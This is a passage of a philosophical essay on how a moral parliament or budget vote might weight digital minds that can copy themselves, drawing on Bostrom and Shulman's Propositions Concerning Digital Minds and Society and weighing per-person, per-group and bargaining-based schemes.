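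Suppose one of C's ten supporters is a digital mind who makes a hundred copies of herself. If every copy has a delegate with weight 1, C's share of the budget rises from 10% to 55%, or to 90% with 800 copies.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of very tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Regulation would mean monitoring privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector with full access, which would report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories of the inspection.

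Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that governments might limit the political power of illegally made copies, so that people gain less by making them. This is in tension with another of their principles, that two otherwise identical minds have the same moral status however they were created. They reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. Still, the copies didn't choose to exist illegally. In the same list, Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, whose members would badly need someone to speak for them. A designer who reduces their weight would have to protect their basic interests in some other way.

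Copies could also share a single unit of weight. Bostrom and Shulman propose that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, and mention intellectual property and reputation. If the same applied to weight in a parliament, the digital supporter of C and all her copies would have one unit between them, and C would stay at 10%. This is right if they are all one person. But copies that have led separate lives for ten years may want different things, and if there were a thousand of them, each would have only a thousandth of a human's weight.

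What the copies want also matters. On Bostrom and Shulman's view, running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. A thousand copies could therefore have a thousand times as much at stake in whether anyone mistreats them. That doesn't mean their shared opinion about C deserves a thousand times as much weight as evidence, because they all got it from the same source.

Shulman and Bostrom also examine more general ways to set weights. Methods that give every agent an equal say, based only on the structure of its preferences, might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Weights based on bargaining power would stop minds with enormous needs from claiming more than their power could secure. But such weights come close to "might makes right" and give no guidance to people who want to help the weak.

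*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects to the whole approach, arguing that the list tries to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without accounting for the fact that the Declaration's basic categories won't survive an explosion in machine intelligence. If nobody can tell where one person stops and another begins, an organiser can no longer assume that persons are easier to identify than value groups.

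### Slightly altered copies

Grouping people by values puts all exact copies in the same group, so with equal group weighting, C keeps its third of the budget however many copies its supporters make. Grouping makes no difference if groups are weighted by headcount, and 800 copies still raise C's share to 90%.

But C's supporters could instead create minds that all want C but differ in their answers to the organiser's other questions. If she treats each set of answers as a separate group, and A and B have one group each, C needs eighteen groups for 90% of the weight. It already has one, so seventeen new minds would be enough. Even if every group needed at least ten members, 170 would be enough. Equal group weighting therefore prevents a manipulation that takes 800 exact copies but allows one that takes far fewer altered copies.

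The organiser could give less weight to minds with similar values, but people who design minds can also choose how much those minds' values differ. She could instead make every altered copy share the weight of the mind it came from. This would work against the seventeen variants if she could trace their origin, but not against minds that a company trained from scratch to favour C.

A parliament that votes only once can protect itself more simply, by fixing its membership before anyone can copy minds. Copies made later would give their makers no extra weight. But those copies, and everyone else born after that date, would depend on the goodwill of the people who already had delegates. Bostrom and Shulman advise preferring to create minds whose wishes don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. If creators followed this advice, leaving the new minds out would do less harm.
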